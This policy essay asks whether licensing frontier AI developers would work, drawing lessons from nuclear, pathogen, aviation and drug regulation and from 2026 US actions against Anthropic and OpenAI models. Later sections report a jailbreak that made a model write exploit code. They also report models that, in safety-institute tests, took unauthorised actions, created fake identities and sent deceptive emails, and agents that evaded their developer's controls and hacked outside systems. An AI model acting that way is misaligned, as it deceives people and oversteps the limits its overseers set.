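A threshold determines which developers have to apply for a licence. To judge whether licensing would make anyone safer, we can look at how it has worked for reactors, disease laboratories, airlines and new medicines, which governments have licensed for decades. In all of these schemes, officials assess things they can check, such as money, staff, criminal records and test results, rather than an applicant's wisdom.

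| American scheme and who decides | What needs permission | What applicants show about themselves | What they show about the product or work | How they can lose permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Building or running a reactor | Technical and financial qualifications | A safety analysis of the design and site | False statements; breaking the licence terms |
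| Pathogens: health and agriculture departments | Having, using or transferring a listed germ or toxin | A site that passes inspection; staff who pass a records check | A description of the planned work | Failure to follow the rules |
| Aviation: Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Department of Transportation | Producing a new design; running an airline | Competent managers, enough money, a record of obeying the law | Ground and flight tests | Unsafe designs or operations |
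| Drugs: Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Selling a new drug | Proper factories and honest trial records | Trials showing that the drug is safe and works | New evidence of harm; false data |

### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the NRC consider "the character of the applicant" as well as its technical and financial qualifications. Character is the closest any of these schemes comes to testing for wisdom, and a case from the 1980s shows how hard it is to apply. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and its owner later wanted to restart the undamaged reactor beside it. While the NRC was considering the restart, it learned that operators had cheated on their licensing exams. In 1984 the company that had run the plant pleaded guilty to a charge over falsified leak tests. The NRC still allowed the restart in 1985, after the owner had moved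 the plant to a new subsidiary and changed its managers, in effect treating bad character as a fault the company could fix.

Britain licenses the operator of each nuclear site and assesses new reactor designs separately. A standard licence condition requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. An AI regulator could usefully copy this condition, because a developer could lose half its safety researchers in a month while its published framework stayed the same.

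A company can hold a licence and still deceive the regulator. In 2002 workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure coolant. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had been trying to spare the company financial harm. In 2006 the operator, which never lost its licence, admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

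The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted the cores of five reactors. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, which makes one melted core per 4,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for American reactors is less than one damaged core per 10,000 years. The comparison is rough because three of the five cores melted in one disaster. We also can't use it to measure what licensing achieved, because there are no similar unlicensed reactors to compare with.

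The expense and delay of licensing are easier to see than its benefits. NuScale, an American company, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design. It applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified the design in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its customers cancelled the first power station planned to use the design, after its estimated cost rose sharply. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

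### Dangerous pathogens

American laboratories need permission to keep "select agents", which are officially listed dangerous germs and poisons such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024 explains that a laboratory must describe its buildings, staff and planned work. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets a certificate, which it must normally renew at least every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access.

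The FBI's check on people seeking access to dangerous pathogens is narrow. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He kept his access for several years after the checks began. Nothing in his records disqualified him, though psychiatrists who later reviewed his medical history thought that history should have.

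The program's safety record looks excellent. The program reports that this work has killed no workers in regulated laboratories since 2003, and that there have been no reported illnesses among the public. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, a category that includes worker exposures, and none caused illness. No laboratory had its registration suspended or revoked that year.

But the program's safety record covers only the pathogens on its list. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain that the rules exempted as harmless. The strain was weakened by a lack of iron, and Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that left him with too much of it. The program's record leaves out his death, much as a licensing board's record would leave out a catastrophe caused by a model below the compute threshold.

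Some incidents also go unreported. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents worldwide, including accidents and deliberate attacks. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of them. The program's own reports also missed several American incidents that were already public. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers have reason to keep quiet because they expect blame, and laboratories because they fear losing money. AI developers have the same reasons not to report incidents.

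Some of the most experienced institutions have also had failures. In 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to less secure laboratories, potentially exposing more than 80 scientists. An Army laboratory mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories, according to Scientific American. The CDC helps run the program that regulates it. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw.

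Secure buildings alone do not prevent laboratory accidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, in which mistakes by staff following procedures caused 69 per cent. The SARS virus escaped from high-security laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and mainland China soon after the 2003 epidemic. One of the infected researchers in Beijing passed it to her mother, who died.

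Comparing countries does not settle how well licensing works. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, counted 3.8 exposure incidents per 100 licences. The American figure for 2024 is about 119 releases per 100 registered organisations. The American rate is about 31 times as high, but the gap doesn't measure relative danger, because Canada also licenses many laboratories that handle milder germs, a large American university counts as one organisation, and the two countries define incidents differently.

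*Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues that tried to measure how much the American rules hindered research. It compared the number of papers published per $1 million of funding before and after 2002, when the rules became much stricter.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
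| *Klebsiella*, which the rules don't cover | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the cost per paper would otherwise have risen as it did for *Klebsiella*, other factors made anthrax papers 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 1.5 times as expensive. The rules were probably one of them, but funding also surged after the anthrax attacks, and the kind of research may have changed. The total number of papers on both germs rose, so the rules did not shut the field down.

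Registration can take years. One of the seven new registrations that the program approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations, which is a lot for a program that now covers 230. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the materials, but it is unclear whether the paperwork contributed to their decision.

### Research that makes germs more dangerous

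The select agent rules mainly control who may have a germ, but the American government is now also restricting what researchers may do to one. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which alters a germ in ways that could make it deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced the suspension's temporary definition of such research with a permanent one and prohibited federal funding for anything that meets it.

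The policy works in steps:

1. Scientists who want federal money must declare in writing whether their project is dangerous or might be.
2. If it might be, they and their institution assess its risks and benefits, and plan how to keep it from becoming dangerous.
3. A single national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation.
4. If the project later turns out to be dangerous after all, the scientists must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

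The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is safe. A scientist who makes a false declaration can lose federal funding for up to five years.

This is much closer to holding everyone back than to licensing, because the review body checks that the work is not dangerous and refuses dangerous work from even the most careful laboratory.

The ban has two large gaps. First, it covers only federally funded research, although institutions that receive federal money must report similar work that others fund, and the government plans to look at wider controls. Second, it exempts purely computational research unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Someone could therefore use AI to design a new virus without breaking the policy, as long as nobody used federal funds to make the virus.

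The government replaced a list of germs with a judgment about risk. That should catch dangers a list would miss, like the one that killed Casadaban, but it makes the rule harder to apply. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safe facilities and training than ban research that might help detect or treat disease.

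Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their full guidance, and borderline projects remain suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH (2026) has proposed that every institution it funds to do laboratory work with biohazards submit a written assurance of compliance. The assurance would need NIH's approval and would last four years. It would be something like a licence for the institution, enforced through its grants.

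### Aircraft and airlines

Aviation regulators approve the aircraft and the airline separately. The FAA certifies an aircraft's design, which is what *Certified Safe* proposes a regulator do for AI models and what Amodei had in mind for dangerous releases. An airline needs its own permission to operate. The Department of Transportation checks whether it has competent managers, enough money to cover three months of normal operations without revenue, and a "compliance disposition", which it judges mainly from the applicant's past violations. The FAA examines the airline's manuals and observes its trial flights. Pilots and mechanics also need licences.

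Commercial aviation has become very safe under licensing. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2022, with more than ten million flights a year. The record worsened in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. But the long-term trend is clear. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement.

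Licensing alone can't explain why flying has become safer since 1968, because airlines and aircraft already needed certificates then. Engines also became more reliable, instruments and simulators improved, and investigators learned something from nearly every crash. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Engineers had already invented a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the FAA quickly made it compulsory for large airliners. Investigators can find the cause of a crash and engineers can invent a remedy, but regulators can make every airline install it, even those that would rather save the money, because they can withhold permission to fly.

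Regulators need accurate information to use that power well. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had certified the design and delegated much of the work to Boeing's employees. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Like the operator of Davis-Besse, Boeing knew more than its regulator and misused that advantage. A frontier AI developer would probably have a much greater knowledge advantage over its regulator.

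### Drugs

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine for strep throat that it had dissolved in a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* reports that the company tested the product's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, though they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

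The second disaster, caused by thalidomide, happened mostly abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, repeatedly refused to approve the drug because she wanted better evidence of safety. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the company had given out samples. This contrast is the best evidence in any of the four industries that requiring permission saves people. Companies in Europe and America had the same drug and scientific knowledge, and the main difference was that an American official could refuse approval. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review each application and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

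The FDA now usually takes six to ten months to review an application, after years of trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the median cost of developing a successful drug, including the cost of failures, was about $985 million. Companies would spend some of that even if the law didn't require it, since they also want to know whether their drugs work.

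Drug licensing can harm patients by delaying useful drugs or keeping them off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that those still reaching the market were no better on average. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law. In 1992 drug companies started paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs from the same period had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

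Approving drugs quickly can also do harm. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA staff disputed their data. The finding is relevant to AI proposals that would let a developer release its model if the regulator misses its deadline.

Trials can miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 per cent chance (0.9999^3,000) that it will kill no one in a trial of 3,000 people. If a million people then take it, about 100 will die. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it increased heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. After approving a drug,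 the FDA depends on doctors to report such problems and on being able to stop sales when they do.

### Whether a licence improves quality

Economists have better data on licensing for ordinary jobs than for reactors, because American states license occupations differently. A 2015 White House report reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two. Stricter licensing usually raised prices, by 3 to 16 per cent. Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found in 2011 that stricter rules for American child care centres improved quality but drove some centres out of the market, especially in poorer areas.

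Licensing midwives had a more encouraging result. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940 and found that requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. Many midwives then had no formal training, and doctors already knew that clean hands and instruments prevented deadly infections, so the requirement gave midwives a reason to learn methods that worked.

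I expect a licence for AI developers would do the most good in the same way, by making careless companies adopt precautions that careful ones have already tested, such as protecting model weights. But no developer yet has a tested way to keep control of a system more capable than people.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell ask whether drug approval could be a model for regulating AI. By approval they mean a system in which the government sets minimum experiments and gives permission based partly or wholly on the results. They think simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable odds on the harms, the harm can spread far beyond the user, and many companies may share in building and deploying one system. They don't rule out approval later, but they want governments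 to experiment with other rules and improve their tests first.

Drug licensing is hard to apply to AI because the products differ. A pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year, and the FDA approves it for particular conditions, though doctors can prescribe it for others. An AI model changes with every update, and the same model can be used to plan a holiday, write software or attack a bank. A regulator could approve it for a few uses, but would then need some way to stop users from trying the rest.

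The hazards of advanced AI are also less familiar. Airworthiness rules mostly cover failures that engineers have seen before, and researchers running a drug trial can count deaths and recoveries. Examiners of a frontier model don't know all the harms they should test for, and their tests can miss rare failures, as drug trials do.

In 2019 the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing fixed it. Nobody could do this to a model whose weights are public, because anyone with enough storage can copy them exactly. Pathogens are the closest comparison, since a thief with one vial can grow more, but doing so still takes skill, equipment and time. Regulators who license something as easy to copy as a model have to put most of their effort into preventing the first theft or leak.

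AI also changes much faster than regulators usually work. Open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed ones, so if a developer waited ten months for a drug-style review, a comparable model could be available to download for about seven of those months. A review as long as NuScale's, which took about six years, would make even less sense. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, another developer could train an equally capable model after six years with about 1/380 of the original compute.

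These difficulties apply much more to approving models than to licensing developers. As Ball argued, a company's habits outlast its models, and inspectors already know how to examine security, staffing and reporting in nuclear plants and airlines. The British nuclear licence is therefore a better starting point for AI than the FDA's approval of drugs. But the British regulator also checks that the reactor design is safe, and would not let even an excellent operator run a reactor that nobody knew how to shut down.

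## Who should decide, and how that power can be abused

Whoever grants permission to build AI has to be fit for the job too. A regulator may understand a model less well than its developer does, and officials may be tempted to put their own interests first. A president can use licensing to punish a critic, and a cautious agency can protect itself by refusing every doubtful application. Even a regulator with excellent judgment would have to answer Estlund's question of what gives it the right to decide.

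Democracies usually assign this kind of power through a law that specifies who decides, on what grounds, and who can overrule them. In 2026 the American government controlled the release of new models from two leading developers without a law written for that purpose.

### How Fable and Mythos went offline

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The narrower order he signed on 2 June asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.

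Under the order, taking part was voluntary, and the relevant section did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the order also set up a review before release and classified tests run by the National Security Agency.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

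Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

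If that is right, the order removed an ability that anyone could have got from an older model. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's. Duncan (2026) reported on 18 June that officials had still given no public explanation and House members from both parties were demanding one.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before.

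Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, in its letter, relied on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with officials on how it released current and future models. The department could impose the licensing requirement again if Anthropic broke those promises or if circumstances changed.

### GPT-5.6, the August framework and the September accord

The White House then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

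OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but objected to making it permanent. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems. Government staff tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission to proceed, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." That may be legally true, but OpenAI had just watched the government force its main competitor's best product off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Altman said OpenAI made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests the review had some effect, though it does not show whether the model became safer.

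In early August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but would not publish it. The threshold that determines which models the framework covers is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, though developers can learn the threshold "as appropriate".

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the private framework seems to cover closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Developers would hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and their own staff would have limited access to it during the review. Limiting staff access is a good idea because most earlier proposals did little about private use of unreleased models.

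On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company training and deploying frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

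The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) adds that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In less than four months, the administration had gone from shutting down a company's best models to trusting companies to supervise themselves, which would have left developers little basis for predicting its next decision.

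### Licensing without law

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government was deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early and when companies could release them. The think tank often opposes Trump, but people with other politics agreed. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

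The charge is fair, because the export controls required Anthropic to get official approval before a foreigner could use its models, which is a licensing requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of laws that govern transfers of sensitive technology. The June order did not prevent it, because the order's disclaimer stated only that one section created no new licensing power. Officials could still use an existing one.

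The old power also comes with unusually weak checks. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the law that normally lets courts review agency actions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the statute, but that is much harder than showing that officials ignored the evidence.

The administration also had a decent case for acting against Anthropic, because no statute dealt with a model as good at hacking as Mythos. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

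Nolan reports that in July, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. The institute had switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access, so they were not set up as they are for ordinary customers. But the officials who worried in June about users tricking the models had considered only part of the danger.

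The government probably needed the power to stop a release quickly, but it did not need to keep its reasons secret from the public. That secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether officials used the power well. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this happened in 2026, but with a secret list of trusted partners it would be hard to detect.

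Anthropic had particular reason to worry about favouritism because, earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government that buys AI has a stake in the terms a developer accepts, so the officials who grant permission to develop AI should not also negotiate contracts.

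### Who gains when few may develop

Licensing has often protected people who already have a licence. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, received 79 applications from companies wanting to enter the scheduled domestic industry and granted none. An applicant had to show both that it was fit to run an airline and that the public needed another one, and existing airlines could dispute the need. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Officials still check a new airline's fitness, but they no longer ask whether the market has room for it.

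North Carolina let practising dentists dominate the board that regulated them. The board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, although most of the complaints behind the campaign were about low prices, not injuries. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law.

A licence can also require training that has nothing to do with the work. The Mississippi Center for Public Policy's *There are alternatives to occupational licensing* describes how the state closed Dipa Bhattarai's eyebrow-threading business because she lacked a licence, which required 600 hours of classes that didn't cover threading. The centre campaigns against such rules and picked a striking case, but an AI regulator could make the same mistake by requiring every developer to copy the largest companies' procedures.

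These cases show why a licensing law should let officials consider only safety. They do not show that AI should go unlicensed, since cheap teeth whitening is much less dangerous than a frontier model. Some states have tried to limit their boards in this way. A law published by the Florida Senate forbids boards to create "unreasonably restrictive and extraordinary standards" that keep qualified people out. The Georgia General Assembly's *2020 Georgia Code* (2020) requires new licences to be necessary for citizens' safety and well-being, and authorises periodic reviews of the bodies that issue them.

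Supporters of AI licensing reply that the burden would fall mainly on the leading AI companies. Belfield argues that complying would cost these companies a small fraction of what they already spend. Suppose a licence costs $30 million a year in staff, tests and legal work. That is 0.3 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 30 per cent for one that spends $100 million.

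Belfield is right if the threshold leaves small companies alone. But a small company faces the full cost for the first time just as it becomes ready to challenge the leaders. Government could reduce this problem by paying for a newcomer's first evaluation.

Smaller laboratories already feel shut out. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework. Developers of open-weight models seem to fall outside it, which spares them a review and might help them catch up. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington.

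Concentration also makes political abuse easier. A president can more easily influence what most chatbots tell people about an election if three companies make them than if thirty do. But if thirty companies could build a very dangerous model, a regulator would have ten times as many to watch. Jeremy Howard's fear of concentrated power and the fear of proliferation are both reasonable, and a licence that reduces one danger will often increase the other.

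### Whether company heads should set the pace

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September call for pacing, but the political writer Dave Karpf did not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. However, he thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

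Amodei wants to place outside evaluators inside each company, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's best argument is his reply that bank supervisors are backed by government power. He thinks evaluators without that power would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Pay is one reason evaluators may not be independent of the companies they evaluate. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for $80,000, a fifth as much, has a strong reason to apply for a job there and to avoid annoying the people who would make the hiring decision. If Anthropic pays the evaluator enough to match its own salaries, the evaluator depends on its money.

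Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had argued since June that government should be able to block dangerous releases. But a company head can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the kind that suits the company. Anthropic's customers, investors and staff all gain if it stays ahead. The public should listen to Amodei about what models can do, but be more sceptical of his views on how much risk is acceptable.

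Experts can be independent even when industry has most of the money. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories were just inside the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and that the factories then polluted less.

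An AI regulator could copy all of this, charging developers a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. It could also bar evaluators, for a year or two, from joining a company they had examined. Checking AI would still be harder than checking pollution, because few people are qualified to do it and there is no agreed instrument for rechecking their results.

### How to limit a licensing body

Published criteria would have helped most in 2026. Companies would have known what to prepare for, and the public could have judged whether officials treated all companies alike. The tests can stay secret, just as an exam board publishes its syllabus but not its questions.

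Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards. It would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A public scale would have let the Commerce Department explain why it disagreed. But the companies should not have the final say on the scale, because it could determine when officials may stop their products.

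Any halt should also come with written reasons and a right to appeal to a court. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security and know little about AI, but officials who have to defend their decisions in court are less likely to make the most arbitrary ones.

Time limits can help or harm, depending on what happens when time runs out. If an emergency halt expires unless officials produce more evidence, they cannot hold up a company indefinitely on suspicion alone. But OpenAI's plan would let a missed deadline clear a model for release, which it should not do.

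The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a president's decision. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has generally had to do this by passing a law, which the president can veto. An order that lapses unless Congress or a court extends it would be a stronger check.

Every extra check makes it harder to stop both harmless and dangerous models. Suppose an agency, an outside evaluator and a court each recognise 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly condemn 20 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

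| Who must agree to stop a model | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99% | 49% |
| Any two | 90% | 10% |
| All three | 51% | 1% |

In practice all three would rely on much of the same evidence, so they would often be wrong together. Still, judging by the table, a reasonable compromise for emergencies would be to let one official halt a model for a few days, and require at least one other body to agree before the halt could continue. Mistaken halts would then be fairly common but short.

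Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's newsletter that oversight belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it, not inside the national security apparatus. Intelligence agencies know more about cyberattacks than a civilian regulator would, so the regulator would need their advice, but it could still make the decision itself.

### Anthropic's draft bill

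In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could seek to block a model's release or use only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

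Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing its work to alert the Commerce Department, which could then go to a federal judge for an order suspending the model. Other federal agencies could not suspend it under the framework. The bill would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

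An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill contained the proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Amodei's June essay also listed automated research among the risks that could justify blocking a model, and the draft, as Politico described it, omits this risk.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. He is probably right about that, since the Commerce Department acted alone in June and gave no public explanation, whereas under the draft it would have to convince a judge. People who mainly fear an arbitrary president will see this court check as the point of the bill, but it will look like a serious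 flaw to those more worried about the models.

The requirement to ask a judge is easier to defend, because it need not take long. Courts can issue emergency orders within hours in other kinds of case. The greater difficulty is what the government would have to prove. California uses nearly the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but mainly to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft would make them a condition for stopping a model, and would also require the danger to be imminent.

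OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's controls in July, but the damage was minimal, so the government might have struggled to meet the test even while the attack was under way. The reported wording also leaves unclear how likely the harm must be. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people next month, the expected toll would be 200 deaths, but the company's lawyers could still argue that the harm was too unlikely to meet the test.

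The draft fits how Anthropic had negotiated before. In July it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek such orders, which helped hold up a bipartisan Senate bill, according to Punchbowl's sources as reported in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. It also pushed for companies to disclose more about their risks than some senators wanted.

Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill, which had made some safety advocates "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November principles, which would let officials intervene in training and internal use, go well beyond the draft. Anthropic had good reason to want limits on a power that had just been used to shut down its best product, but for the same reason it should not be the one to draft them.

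### Rivals abroad

Neither an American licence nor China's filing rules bind laboratories in the other country. The American government can control what foreigners buy from American companies, but the June order encouraged other countries to rely less on American AI, according to a report described by MeriTalk. The more countries do so, the less leverage a future American rule will have.

Belfield proposes institutions that use access to advanced chips as an incentive. Countries would first regulate their own frontier developers, and in time might require approval before each large training run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check those national systems and help members share in AI's benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed the agency's checks could import the best chips.

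The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each advanced chip its own number, followed by random audits. Inspectors might later send chips a mathematical challenge at unexpected times. A chip busy with a secret training run would respond late, so inspectors would be able to tell that it was busy without seeing what it was running.

Chips are a promising target for control because many stages of their production have only one to three suppliers worldwide. Belfield compares this with equipment covered by nuclear export rules, where each item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The largest training runs may also be hard to hide. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a single run could take 2 × 10^29 operations and use as much electricity as a city of a million people.

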